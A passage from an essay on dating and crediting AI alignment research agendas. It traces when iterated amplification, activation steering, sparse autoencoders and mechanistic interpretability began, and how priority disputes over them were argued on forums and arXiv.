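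A 1991 case about a gene for a blood hormone suggests another reason for caution about early posts. The American appeals court held that the inventors could not have conceived of the gene until they had isolated it, because they could not describe it well enough beforehand. Machine learning researchers also often discover what a method consists of by trying it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made several changes to their method because early experiments showed that the changes helped. This favours dating an agenda from its first working result, but a purely theoretical agenda, with nothing to build, might then never have a start date. The two patent terms therefore help describe how far an idea had got by a certain date, but they don't replace the four dates.

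### How far to trust the records

A reliable record shows that something had happened by a certain day, but it can't rule out an earlier start. Further searching can therefore move the first date earlier, but can move it later only if the original record turns out to be wrong. Several kinds of record are misleading in predictable ways.

People often write a text well before they publish it. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a critique of Christiano's approach on 16 March 2018, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it on 19 May (MIRI 2018). Yudkowsky gave both dates, but most authors don't, and an idea can stay in an unpublished draft for much longer than two months.

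Papers on arXiv have the opposite problem, since their contents can be much newer than their dates. Lambert's textbook has been on arXiv since April 2025, but a recent version has 11 September 2026 on its title page. That version includes a section on persona vectors, patterns inside a model that correspond to character traits, and the paper that introduced them came out in the summer of 2025. Dating the whole book to April 2025 would place that section before the research it describes. This mistake is easy to avoid because arXiv keeps the earlier versions, and people who argue about priority generally rely on the first one.

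A paper's citations can make an idea look newer than it is. In a 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cite publications from 2012 and 2013 for the TAMER framework, which Knox and Stone had presented in 2008. Dating the framework by those citations would put it four years too late. The paper also cites a 2009 article by Knox and Stone, which is still a year later than their 2008 presentation.

Grants usually come after the work has begun, because applicants need something to propose. Christiano's later writing on amplification acknowledges a grant, with a number beginning 2015, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. His essay on approval came out in December 2014, before that programme paid anyone. The grant is therefore poor evidence of when the thinking started, though it is good evidence that the research was funded.

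Directories of people and organisations can help find candidate teams, but they need checking. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* covers organisations, funders and major events over several decades. AI Watch, a database that Issa Rice develops, dates from 23 October 2017, so its information about earlier years must have been added later. It also honours some removal requests, so a missing name doesn't prove that the person was absent from the field. Rice describes a listing as mostly a sociological sign that someone belongs to the community and says they work on safety.

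### When a post appears twice

Iterated amplification, in which many copies of a weak AI system help to train a stronger one, shows how misleading a timestamp can be. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano describes a system that can't say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how much of each will dissolve in a litre, is told 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together they have answered a question that was too hard for the system alone.

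Christiano published much of this work on a personal blog. The Alignment Forum and LessWrong later reposted it in Christiano (2018), *Iterated Amplification*, a series of 23 texts whose contents page is dated 29 October 2018. Each repost has a new date at the top and the original date, if given, in a note at the bottom.

| Text | First appeared | Date on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's essay on approval | 1 December 2014 | November 2018 |
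| *Humans Consulting HCH* | 29 January 2016 | 25 November 2018 |
| *Capability amplification* | 2 October 2016 | 20 January 2019 |
| *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, by Ajeya Cotra | By 16 March 2018 | 30 November 2018 |

*Capability amplification* falls after the 2019 cutoff if it is given the forum's date, although Christiano had published it more than two years before. The other reposts fall before the cutoff, but their forum dates would still give the wrong answer under the sceptic's rolling age. In September 2022, an agenda that began in October 2018 was not yet four years old, so it would have been a counterexample to the claim that nearly everything was at least five, while one that began by October 2016 was nearly six and would have fitted the claim.

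The mistake is hard to notice because another record seems to confirm it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the first paper on the method, came out in October, and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) announced it on 22 October, a week before the date on the series. A reader could conclude that the idea, the paper and the posts all appeared together. In *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, a reader of the series noticed that many of the articles were "from 2018" and reasonably wondered whether the research had moved on, but some of the articles were considerably older than that.

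A reply can show that a post is older than its listed date. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification*, a page that collects posts on the subject, dates Yudkowsky's critique to 19 May and Cotra's explanation to 30 November 2018. Yudkowsky was responding partly to Cotra's text, so it must have existed more than six months before its listed date. Records kept by a third party can also help. The Future of Life Institute has slides from a January 2017 talk in which Christiano (2017) gave the address of the code for ALBA, an earlier version of iterated amplification that Yudkowsky also criticized.

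The original date can also be wrong for sentences added later. *Capability amplification* contains an undated addition recommending a newer proposal. The 2014 essay has a later note that affects a more important passage. Christiano had doubted that anyone could build an approval-seeking agent by black-box search, which tests possible systems only by their behaviour. The note withdraws that conclusion and extends the idea to gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern neural networks. Someone who quoted the note as a statement from 2014 would credit the essay with a view that it originally argued against. The safest way to date a particular claim is to find a copy that the Internet Archive or another independent service saved at the time.

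### A procedure

For each agenda, record all four dates instead of choosing one:

1. Write the central idea in one sentence before looking for precursors. Otherwise it is tempting to widen the definition whenever an interesting older text turns up.
2. Find the earliest evidence for each event and note its source. For a post, look for an original date at the bottom and a saved copy. For a paper, open the first version.
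3. Give each date a range. The later end is the day by which good evidence shows that the event had happened. The earlier end is the oldest date that a reasonable reading of the evidence allows, or "unknown" if nothing limits it.
4. Check the order. The first paper can't come before the first statement, and a reply can't come before the text it answers.
5. Compare the whole range with the cutoff. If it falls on both sides, mark the agenda as undecided for that event.

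For iterated amplification, the central idea might be to use a weaker system repeatedly to produce training for a stronger one.

| Event | Best date | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | 1959 | Arthur Samuel's draughts program | Unknown to December 2014 |
| First statement | By October 2016 | *Capability amplification* | December 2014 to October 2016 |
| First paper | October 2018 | Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei | October 2018 |
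| First team | 2015 | Grant from the Future of Life Institute | 2015 to October 2018 |

Samuel's program searched several moves ahead and then adjusted its quick evaluation of a position to match the result, which is arguably the same idea on a small scale. A reader who requires many copies working together would not count it as a precursor. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei name a different related method, Expert Iteration, but it dates from 2017, too late to be the first precursor.

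October 2016 is a cautious date for the statement, because Christiano wrote then that he had earlier called the process "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification". The 2014 essay already suggested improving the overseer and the AI together, starting with simple versions of both. The date range for the team is wide because a grant to one researcher may not count as funding a team, while paid staff clearly worked on the 2018 paper. The grant application would probably narrow the range, since it should describe what the money was for.

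## How are disputes over who was first argued and settled?

Researchers who agree on every date in an agenda's history can still disagree about who deserves credit for it. They may differ over whether a forum post counts, whether two methods are the same idea, or whether a team should have known about earlier work. Science has no official body that settles these disputes. Researchers argue in letters, reviews and comment threads, and the closest thing to a settlement is whom later papers cite.

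### Why scientists want to be first

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave a well-known explanation of these disputes in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Scientists give their results away for anyone to use, so the main thing they keep is recognition for having found them. Scientists also prize originality, so someone who comes second may get very little for years of work. Merton thought vanity alone could not explain the disputes, because friends and compatriots with nothing to gain often took up a discoverer's cause and acted as if somebody had broken a rule.

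Official attempts to settle a dispute can go badly. In 1712 the Royal Society in London appointed a committee to decide whether Isaac Newton or Gottfried Leibniz had invented calculus. Newton was the society's president and secretly wrote much of the committee's report, which found for Newton. Historians now generally credit both men with inventing calculus independently.

Researchers often make the same discovery independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the history of science contains thousands of such cases, and cited a list of some 150 that two sociologists had compiled in 1922. He argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. Many people had noticed this before, going back to Francis Bacon, and Merton counted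 the theory itself as a repeated discovery.

In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. For example, Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them again. Merton still thought great scientists were important, because one genius could do the work of many less talented people and so make discoveries sooner.

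According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also argued that scientists' anxiety about priority suggests they expect a rival to make the same discovery soon. A discovery that only one person made may therefore be a multiple that was announced before anyone else could make it. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can say of any such discovery that someone else would have made it. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) objects that Merton was looking for a sociological explanation from the start, and suggests examining individual theorems and the people who proved them.

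*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) tests on a large scale whether breakthroughs tend to be made more than once, independently, and finds that they do. It counts papers as the same discovery when they independently replace the same earlier work in later authors' citations. This is useful evidence, but two papers can replace the same work for different reasons. A language model also selected one of the samples, a set of 624 multiple breakthroughs from 1900 to 2020.

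Even a weaker version of Merton's view matters for alignment. If several groups were close to an idea, the date of the first announcement is good evidence of when the field got it, but poor evidence that the field would have lacked it without the group that announced it first.

### Steering a model by adding a vector

The dispute over activation steering took place almost entirely in public, so readers can follow the arguments closely. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, and several colleagues started the dispute in May 2023 with the LessWrong post *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*.

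GPT-2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, has a series of layers, and each layer changes the list of 1,600 activations that represents a piece of text. Turner's team gave the model the word "Love" and recorded the activations at one layer, then did the same with "Hate" and subtracted the second list from the first. The result is a vector, which is simply a list of numbers that can be added to another list of the same length. While the model was continuing a different text, the team added a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

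*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*_Love − *h*_Hate).

Here *h* is the model's ordinary activation, *h*′ is the altered one, and *c* sets the strength of the effect. The team used *c* = 5. The altered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The team chose that example from thirty attempts, and most of the later examples from three each. But it also took measurements, which showed that a "wedding" vector made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and no worse at predicting unrelated ones. Some vectors failed, and the team searched for about an hour without finding one that would make the model write in French.

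### What the team claimed and conceded

Turner and colleagues called the method "a new scalable way of interacting with language models" in the post's summary and "brand new" in its conclusion. They made a much narrower claim in a footnote, where they wrote that others had already steered a language model by adding vectors to its activations, but that they were the first to do it without using optimisation to find the vectors.

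Turner's team named two predecessors. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues started with a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it until adding it to a smaller version of GPT-2 made the model produce a chosen sentence. They called the results steering vectors, and could change the sentiment of a text by adding and subtracting them. In 2023, Evan Hernandez and colleagues used a similar search to edit facts in a larger model. Both methods required a search for each vector, whereas Turner's team only needed to run the model on two short prompts.

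Turner's team thought this mattered for two reasons. The practical reason was that a researcher could try a new vector almost at once. The scientific reason was that if plain subtraction works, the model probably already represents something like the difference between love and hate as a direction in its activations, whereas a vector found by search might work by exploiting some oddity of the model. That is a real contribution, though much smaller than a new way of interacting with language models. A reader who stopped at the summary could easily have understood the team's claim differently from one who reached the footnote, and much of the argument that followed was about this difference.

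### The complaint about related work

The first reactions were enthusiastic. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment Kwa had seen. By 25 May, Kwa ranked learning from human feedback higher for what it could get systems to do, but still thought editing activations had opened more promising directions.

Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety and posted as Dan H, asked whether posts like this could have more thorough sections on related work. Hendrycks wrote that papers reporting experiments usually discuss at least ten earlier works. After many minutes of looking for a mention of one paper, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Hendrycks had found a single sentence about it in a footnote.

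Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he had quickly counted about ten works in the section and its notes. Hendrycks had thought the section ended after two works because of a break in the formatting. Turner later put the number at fourteen, moved the footnote material into the main text of an appendix, and added headings and a paragraph on task arithmetic.

Habryka and Turner were right about how many papers the post cited. Hendrycks's better argument was that a related-work section should compare the work directly with the closest earlier work, so that a busy reader can quickly see how much is new. A long list of citations can leave that comparison out. Habryka pointed to one of Hendrycks's own papers, where the related-work section was little more than a list. Hendrycks answered that the depth of the comparison should depend on how similar the earlier work is, and that these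 two methods were similar enough to call for experiments comparing them.

Hendrycks also asked whether researchers need to be motivated by existential risk to do relevant work, and whether people who mostly read the Alignment Forum could recognise progress that appeared elsewhere. The task arithmetic paper came from researchers who were not known for worrying about existential risk, but it may have produced something close to what Kwa considered the best achievement in alignment. The sceptic of 2022 needed to answer much the same questions, because the number of new agendas depends partly on whose earlier work counts.

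### Was it the same idea as task arithmetic?

Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had put the task arithmetic paper on arXiv in December 2022. They worked with a model's weights, which normally stay fixed after training. They trained a model further on some task and subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

*τ* = *θ*_after − *θ*_before.

Adding the difference *τ* to the original model made the model better at the task, and subtracting *τ* made it worse. When the task was to produce toxic text, subtracting *τ* made the model less toxic.

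Task arithmetic clearly resembles the "Love" vector, as Turner's team had already acknowledged. In a March 2023 post about steering a maze-solving network, they called task arithmetic a "dual" version of their own technique and said both were useful for alignment. Turner now insisted that activation steering was very different because, unlike task arithmetic, it requires no further training. Another commenter agreed, estimating that activation steering needed orders of magnitude less data and computation. Hendrycks accepted the point about efficiency but asked whether activation steering worked as well as task arithmetic, and the commenter agreed that a reviewer could reasonably ask for that comparison.

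Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, found the post hard to engage with for the same reason as Hendrycks. After Turner replied, Steinhardt argued at greater length that Hendrycks had focused too much on one paper, and that the closest comparison was a large body of work on vision models, where researchers had been adding activation vectors for years. He regarded all of this work as variations on one idea, controlling a model's behavior by modifying its activations or weights. In his view, Turner's team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use that interested them.

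Steinhardt granted that the post cited work from most of these areas. He objected to the word "new" because it could mislead readers, and Kwa's comment suggested that it had.

The argument about optimisation was more technical. Steinhardt wrote that taking a simple average is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent", the usual training procedure. In one case this is exactly true. Suppose a researcher trains a simple linear classifier, with weights *w*, to tell the "Love" activations from the "Hate" ones. If *w* starts at zero, the classifier gives each answer a probability of one half, and the first step of standard training sets

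*w* = (*η*/2)(*h*_Love − *h*_Hate),

where *η* is the size of the step. That is Turner's vector, apart from its length.

But Subramani's team, which did the closest earlier work on language models, adjusted its vectors over many steps by checking what the whole model wrote, not by training such a classifier. The first of those steps might not have pointed in the direction that subtraction gives. So Steinhardt's equivalence is a good reason to doubt that avoiding optimisation is a large conceptual advance, but it doesn't show that Subramani's team had already done what Turner's team did.

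The vision work is a more serious problem for the claim of novelty. In 2015 Anders Larsen and colleagues found vectors for visual attributes in a model that generates faces, using an approach that Turner's team called very similar to its own. A year later Tom White made a "smile vector" by subtracting the average vector for faces without a smile from the average for faces with one. Neither method needed a separate search to find the vector. The most defensible claim is therefore that Turner's team was the first to steer a *language* model this way.

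### Does a forum post establish priority?

One commenter argued that the task arithmetic paper, too, deserved less credit, because users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since October 2022, two months before the paper. Hendrycks replied that such work takes months to write up, so it was not obvious who had been first in every sense. Hendrycks wrote that the usual standard is the date when a paper of normal length first appears on arXiv. Conferences count only published papers as prior art, but most researchers go by arXiv.

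Hendrycks argued that if a fragment were enough to claim an idea, researchers would have an "arms race" to post snippets before doing careful work. This is a good argument for withholding credit from a one-line suggestion, but it is weaker against Turner's post, which had experiments, failures, code and an appendix on earlier work. Steinhardt described the post as far more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong. The arXiv rule is attractive because length and format are easy to check, but here they are a poor guide to how much work the team had done.

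Another participant thought it silly to hold a LessWrong post to the standard of a peer-reviewed paper, writing, "This is a forum, not a journal." A related suggestion was to treat posting as submitting to a journal, with comments about missing references replacing the referee's report. The thread worked rather like that. Turner thanked Steinhardt and said the comments would probably improve both the post and the paper the team was preparing.

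Readers also improved the research. One found a crude way to make a small model produce something like French, after the team had failed to find a French vector. Another ran a blind trial of the team's advice to subtract "Hate" and found that adding "Love" alone worked about as well. An arXiv paper can attract such help too, but the team would have had to write it first.

The defence that a forum is not a journal excuses an informal author from a complete survey of the literature, but a claim to have found something new means the same thing wherever it appears. In an earlier discussion, Steinhardt had explained why leaving out comparisons is a problem. When skimming a post that seemed familiar, Steinhardt could not tell whether the author had something new to add, was explaining a known idea better, or was reinventing it without realising, and so usually stopped reading. A sentence or two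 on the closest earlier work would have distinguished these cases.

### Where the credit went

Turner's team put its full paper on arXiv on 20 August 2023. On LessWrong, *ActAdd steering language models without optimization* announced the paper as a write-up of the earlier work with a few more systematic tests. The May post had called the method brand new, but the announcement more carefully called it "unusual in not needing gradient descent or training data".

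The paper is now titled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), and its abstract credits Subramani's team with the steering vector. The abstract is newer than the paper's 2023 date, since it reports results on LLaMA-3, which Meta released in April 2024.

Turner's team may not have been first under the arXiv rule, though, even with the method it had posted in May. In June 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published *Inference-Time Intervention*, which roughly doubled a language model's score on a test of truthfulness by adding vectors to its activations. Li's team calculated the vectors from the average difference between true and false answers, but it trained simple classifiers to decide where in the model to add them. A strict reader could say that this training counts as optimisation. A reader who disagrees would have to give Li's team priority under the rule, although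 Turner's forum post came out about three weeks earlier.

Later work uses terms from both Subramani and Turner. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, list "supervised steering vectors" among the methods they compare, keeping the term from Subramani's paper. Arb Research's 2025 review has an entry for activation engineering, the name that Turner's team introduced. Wu and colleagues also made the kind of experimental comparison that Hendrycks had asked for. When they began, more than a year after the thread, no benchmark existed for comparing these methods directly. They found that asking for the desired behavior in a prompt steered the model better than any of the methods that alter its activations.

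If the central idea is to control a model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, the four dates are as follows.

| Event | Best date | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | 2015 | Larsen's attribute vectors for faces | 2013 to May 2022 |
| First statement | March 2023 | Turner's post on a maze-solving network | March to May 2023 |
| First paper | June 2023 | *Inference-Time Intervention* | June to August 2023 |
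| First team | By May 2023 | Grant to Turner's team from the Long-Term Future Fund | Unknown to May 2023 |

The range for the precursor starts in 2013 because researchers had shown by then that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen" in a model's representation of words. The arithmetic is the same, but nobody was using it to control a model's behavior. For readers who count only language models, the range ends with Subramani's paper.

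The best date for the precursor is before 2019, and the other three dates are well after it. The sceptic of 2022 and a critic could therefore agree on every event in the table and still disagree about whether activation steering is new. The sceptic could call it an old idea by counting work on images, and the critic could call it a new agenda by dating it from when someone proposed it for alignment.

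### Sparse autoencoders and the meaning of "first"

The activation steering dispute was mainly about whether two methods were the same. With sparse autoencoders, two groups used the same method and published within three weeks of each other.

A single number inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as a programming language and a kind of legal document. One explanation is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction across many numbers, and the directions overlap. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a rap about interpretability research, describes a sparse autoencoder's job as disentangling these directions so that each has its own place. The commentary also explains a line in the rap that calls training sparse autoencoders more art than science.

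A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that a researcher trains on the activations of a larger one. It converts an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, and then tries to reconstruct *x* from that list. The training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|),

where *x̂* is the reconstruction. The first part penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises every number in the longer list that isn't zero, so the network learns to use only a few at a time, and *λ* sets how strong that pressure is. If the training succeeds, each number in the list becomes active for something that a person can recognise.

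Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted a paper on arXiv on 15 September 2023 that applied this method to two small open models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. They broke the 512 neurons of a single-layer model into more than 4,000 features and examined several in detail, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text.

The two papers came out nineteen days apart, which is too short a time for the second project to have grown out of the first paper. Anthropic's report had more than twenty authors and must have taken months. The order of publication is therefore some evidence of how long each group took to write up its results, but hardly any evidence of who had the idea first. Later authors often cite the two papers together, which seems fair.

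However, they were not independent in Merton's sense. In September 2022 Anthropic researchers had published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which explained how overlapping directions could arise and discussed ways of separating them. That December Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum describing how they had used sparse autoencoders to recover overlapping features from artificial data whose true features they knew. Sharkey was later an author of the September 2023 paper. Members of that group had also posted early results on LessWrong during the summer, so each group could read much of the other's thinking.

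The underlying idea is much older. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a system to describe small pieces of photographs with as few active elements as possible, and the elements it learned resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. In 2021 Olshausen and three other researchers used sparse coding to analyse the activations of BERT, a language model from Google. It is therefore hard to argue that either group in 2023 was the first to break a language model's activations into sparse parts. But the 2021 team used a different procedure to find the parts, so the 2023 groups could still claim to be early in using *autoencoders* for this.

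| Event | Best date | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | 1996 | Olshausen and Field's work on images | 1996 to March 2021 |
| First statement | December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's interim report | September to December 2022 |
| First paper | 15 September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | September to October 2023 |
| First team | By December 2022 | Conjecture staff wrote the interim report | 2021 to October 2023 |

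The date a team was first assigned to sparse autoencoders is the least certain. Anthropic had an interpretability group from 2021, but it worked on many things. The 2022 report does not prove that Conjecture had assigned anyone specifically to sparse autoencoders. Anthropic had clearly done so by October 2023.

"First" could refer to at least five groups: those who invented sparse coding, applied it to a language model, proposed autoencoders for this problem in alignment, published a full paper, or gave the most detailed demonstration. A claim of priority is useful only if it specifies which one it means. Being first is also weak evidence of a method's value. Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods at both steering a model and detecting concepts in it.

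### Can unpublished work have priority?

In both cases the earlier work was public. Suppose instead that a university team has found a new enzyme and discussed the work with an AI system, but has not yet published. The company that makes the system then announces the same enzyme, which its own researchers found by using the system to search DNA databases.

Under the arXiv rule, the university team has no priority because it has published nothing. Merton gives the similar example of Cavendish, whose private papers let historians establish that he made certain discoveries first. Other scientists could not build on those discoveries until somebody else made them again. A private record can therefore prove who found something, but it doesn't change when the field learned of it.

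The imagined case differs from Cavendish's because the team disclosed its work to a system owned by the company that later announced the finding. If information passed from the team to the company, the discoveries would not be independent, and the company would owe the team credit regardless of who published first. Similarity between the findings would not prove this on its own, because Merton's theory offers an innocent explanation, that both groups could have searched similar databases for much the same thing. Good evidence would have to include dated records of what the team told the system and what instructions and data the company's researchers gave it.

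Alignment researchers have reason to care how private records are treated, because they too keep some ideas private and discuss unfinished work with AI systems. A private record should count as evidence for the range of dates given to an agenda, while the first public text remains its first statement. Credit is separate from dating, and a team that can document earlier work deserves acknowledgement as an independent discoverer, even if it cannot claim to have published first.

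### The rules in use

People in these disputes relied on several rules, often without saying so. The rules for public work give the following results for the two alignment methods.

| Rule | Steering a language model by simple subtraction | Using sparse autoencoders to interpret language models |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest public text | Turner's team, May 2023 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, December 2022 |
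| First full paper on arXiv | Li's team, June 2023 | Cunningham's team, September 2023 |
| First peer-reviewed publication | Li's team, December 2023 | Cunningham's team, 2024 |

Giving credit to the earliest public text rewards openness and speed. This suits a field where researchers share their work publicly and a good post may influence others months before a paper exists. But it also rewards people who post many vague suggestions, as Hendrycks worried. Requiring enough detail for another researcher to try the idea would partly address this, and Turner's post would easily meet that requirement.

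Under the arXiv rule, people get credit for finishing a substantial piece of work, and the dates are easy to verify. But arXiv moderators do not referee papers as a journal would, so a full-length paper can still be careless. The rule also favours people who publish in the usual academic places. Anthropic released *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own website, so the rule, read literally, would give it no date. The tables above avoid this problem because their definition of a first paper accepts first publication elsewhere.

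Peer review lets people outside the team check the work and ask for the comparison that Hendrycks wanted. But dating work by when it passes review delays the date by months and may reverse the order of two groups because one had slower referees. This makes the rule a poor way to decide when an idea began, though it is reasonable for deciding what a conference should accept as new.

Accepting private records as evidence rewards careful documentation and keeps a small team from losing all credit to a faster one. But outsiders usually can't check these records, and granting full priority based on them would let people claim an idea they had never helped anyone else use.

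Steinhardt asked for a statement of what a post builds on, which doesn't require a date. This approach favors people who know the literature and describe their contribution narrowly. It would have prevented much of the argument in May 2023, since Turner's footnote already contained an accurate claim. It is harder for newcomers, who may not know that work on images is relevant to language models, but readers can supply a missing reference in the comments within hours.

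Researchers can also reduce the conflict between speed and care by labelling unfinished work. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability team shares ideas and preliminary experiments, some of which it never expects to turn into papers, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. If only full papers counted, those ideas would have no date and the people who had them might get no credit. A labelled note gives an idea a public date, and whoever does the experiments can still get credit for showing that it works.

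## When is a new name only a new name?

A search for earlier work can miss the closest match when that work uses different words. This makes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes, hard to date. Two communities looked inside language models for years with similar methods and mostly separate vocabularies. The agenda is older than 2019 if the later community only renamed what the earlier one was doing, but probably not if the later one had a new idea.

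### From images to language

The term "mechanistic interpretability" comes from Chris Olah and first appeared in public in March 2020, in the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers in the online journal Distill. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain why Olah wanted a new term. Machine learning was then mostly about images, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classifier's answer. Several studies had cast doubt on these maps. Olah has recalled a walk with a senior colleague at Google who dismissed all interpretability research because of their experience with saliency maps. He wanted people like this to see that circuits were different.

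The first article in the thread, *Zoom In*, proposed that a network's basic units are features, such as a curve detector, and that the weights connect simple features into circuits that detect more complex ones. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* treats these claims as the field's foundation. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticise much of what came later, concede that the approach was "crucial and novel within computer vision".

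Several of the researchers who had worked on images moved to Anthropic, where they started a second series of articles, about transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Wiegreffe (2024) dates the switch to transformers to December 2021 and the series' report on induction heads to March 2022. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier words, and induction heads are attention heads that help it continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", they find an earlier "A" and predict the "B" that followed it.

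By then other researchers had been looking inside language models for about five years. From 2016 they used probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to see whether it can recover information such as a word's part of speech. They also looked for single neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, and often altered them to check that the output changed. In 2019 some teams found that attention patterns correlated with grammar, and another found a causal connection. This community had its own workshop from 2018 and a track at the main computational linguistics conference from 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore describe mechanistic work on language as a direct continuation of an existing field, though they credit the work on induction heads with going further than earlier studies of individual heads.

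### One term, four meanings

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- In the narrow technical sense, it is research that identifies the causal steps inside a network that lead from an input to an output.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research on a network's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is work by members of a particular community, many of whom came to interpretability through concern about AI risk.
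- In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Within a few years, people were using "mechanistic interpretability" in different senses. In 2021 the Anthropic researchers compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. This described a goal but did not limit the methods, so people began to apply the term to any inspection of a model's internals. In a popular 2022 guide, the researcher Neel Nanda avoided a strict definition and said the field felt distinct in its culture and research taste. Many language-processing researchers later adopted the term too. Saphra and Wiegreffe half-jokingly suggest practical reasons for this, since students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

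Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude work such as saliency maps, but it now covers closely related methods. Researchers who call their work mechanistic use gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that includes many saliency maps.

### Evidence of rediscovery

Much of the evidence that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected comes from social media. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the language-processing workshop, wrote that a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations had ignored about five years of related work, including direct precedents. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Shauli Ravfogel thought that many of the claims in another post had already been published.

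These complaints come from one side, and so do Saphra and Wiegreffe, though they discussed their paper with Olah and Nanda. One of their examples, about activation patching, is easier to check. In this technique, a researcher replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input and sees how the output changes. Nanda's guide credited a 2022 paper with the technique, but two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide also classed the technique as mechanistic but the 2022 paper that used it as not mechanistic.

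Publishing habits kept the groups apart. Until mid-2023, researchers in the newer community mostly shared their findings on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers opposed formal publication because they feared it would help others build more powerful AI. Many language-processing researchers did not know about this work. Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability could easily miss the older papers, because the language-model reading lists in popular guides often began with papers from 2021 or 2022. When members of the newer community started submitting to conferences, they preferred general machine-learning venues to those where the earlier papers had appeared.

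### Casper's charge

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote in a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum that interpretability researchers in AI safety had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work. He gave superposition as one of the main examples.

A representation is entangled if its neurons do not match concepts one to one. For example, a neuron might respond to both cats and cars. Circuits researchers call such a neuron polysemantic and attribute many cases to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Casper traced the vocabulary roughly as follows.

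| Year | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Simon Thorpe, on how groups of neurons represent objects | Distributed coding |
| 2012 | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, on neural networks | Entanglement |
| 2016 | Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, on words with several meanings | Polysemous words, superposition |
| 2020 | *Zoom In*, on neurons in image networks | Polysemantic neurons, superposition |

By 2020 "entanglement" was the standard word in machine learning, and Casper complained that *Zoom In* mentioned the research on entanglement only briefly and without a citation. Casper thought the choice of words had split researchers into groups that did not know each other's methods. In 2022, for example, Anthropic researchers made a model's neurons easier to interpret with an activation function that makes neurons in the same layer compete. People working on disentanglement had long used this kind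 of competition, called lateral inhibition, and the 2012 image classifier AlexNet had a version of it.

In May 2023 Casper gave a softer version of the argument on a podcast. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that one of the original papers did discuss disentanglement, and that the paper on the activation function used the words "lateral inhibition", so it did not seem to have reinvented the idea. Casper agreed that the researchers probably knew the earlier work. He was more concerned that their readers did not, and so might give one technique too much attention and its alternatives too little. He also allowed that having two formalisms can help, as Turing machines and the lambda calculus did in the study of computation.

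The softer version is easier to defend. It also replaces the charge that particular researchers reinvented an idea with the charge that a community didn't know about it. The community's ignorance is not evidence about who had the idea first.

### The replies

One reader of the 2023 post thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for some of the examples. Casper had compared interpreting a network with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and argued that safety researchers had not learned from that field's difficulties. The reader found the connection possible but far from obvious. Filan later pointed out that someone interpreting a network has all its weights, whereas program synthesis starts from a description of the task. Casper accepted that translating between programming languages was a closer comparison.

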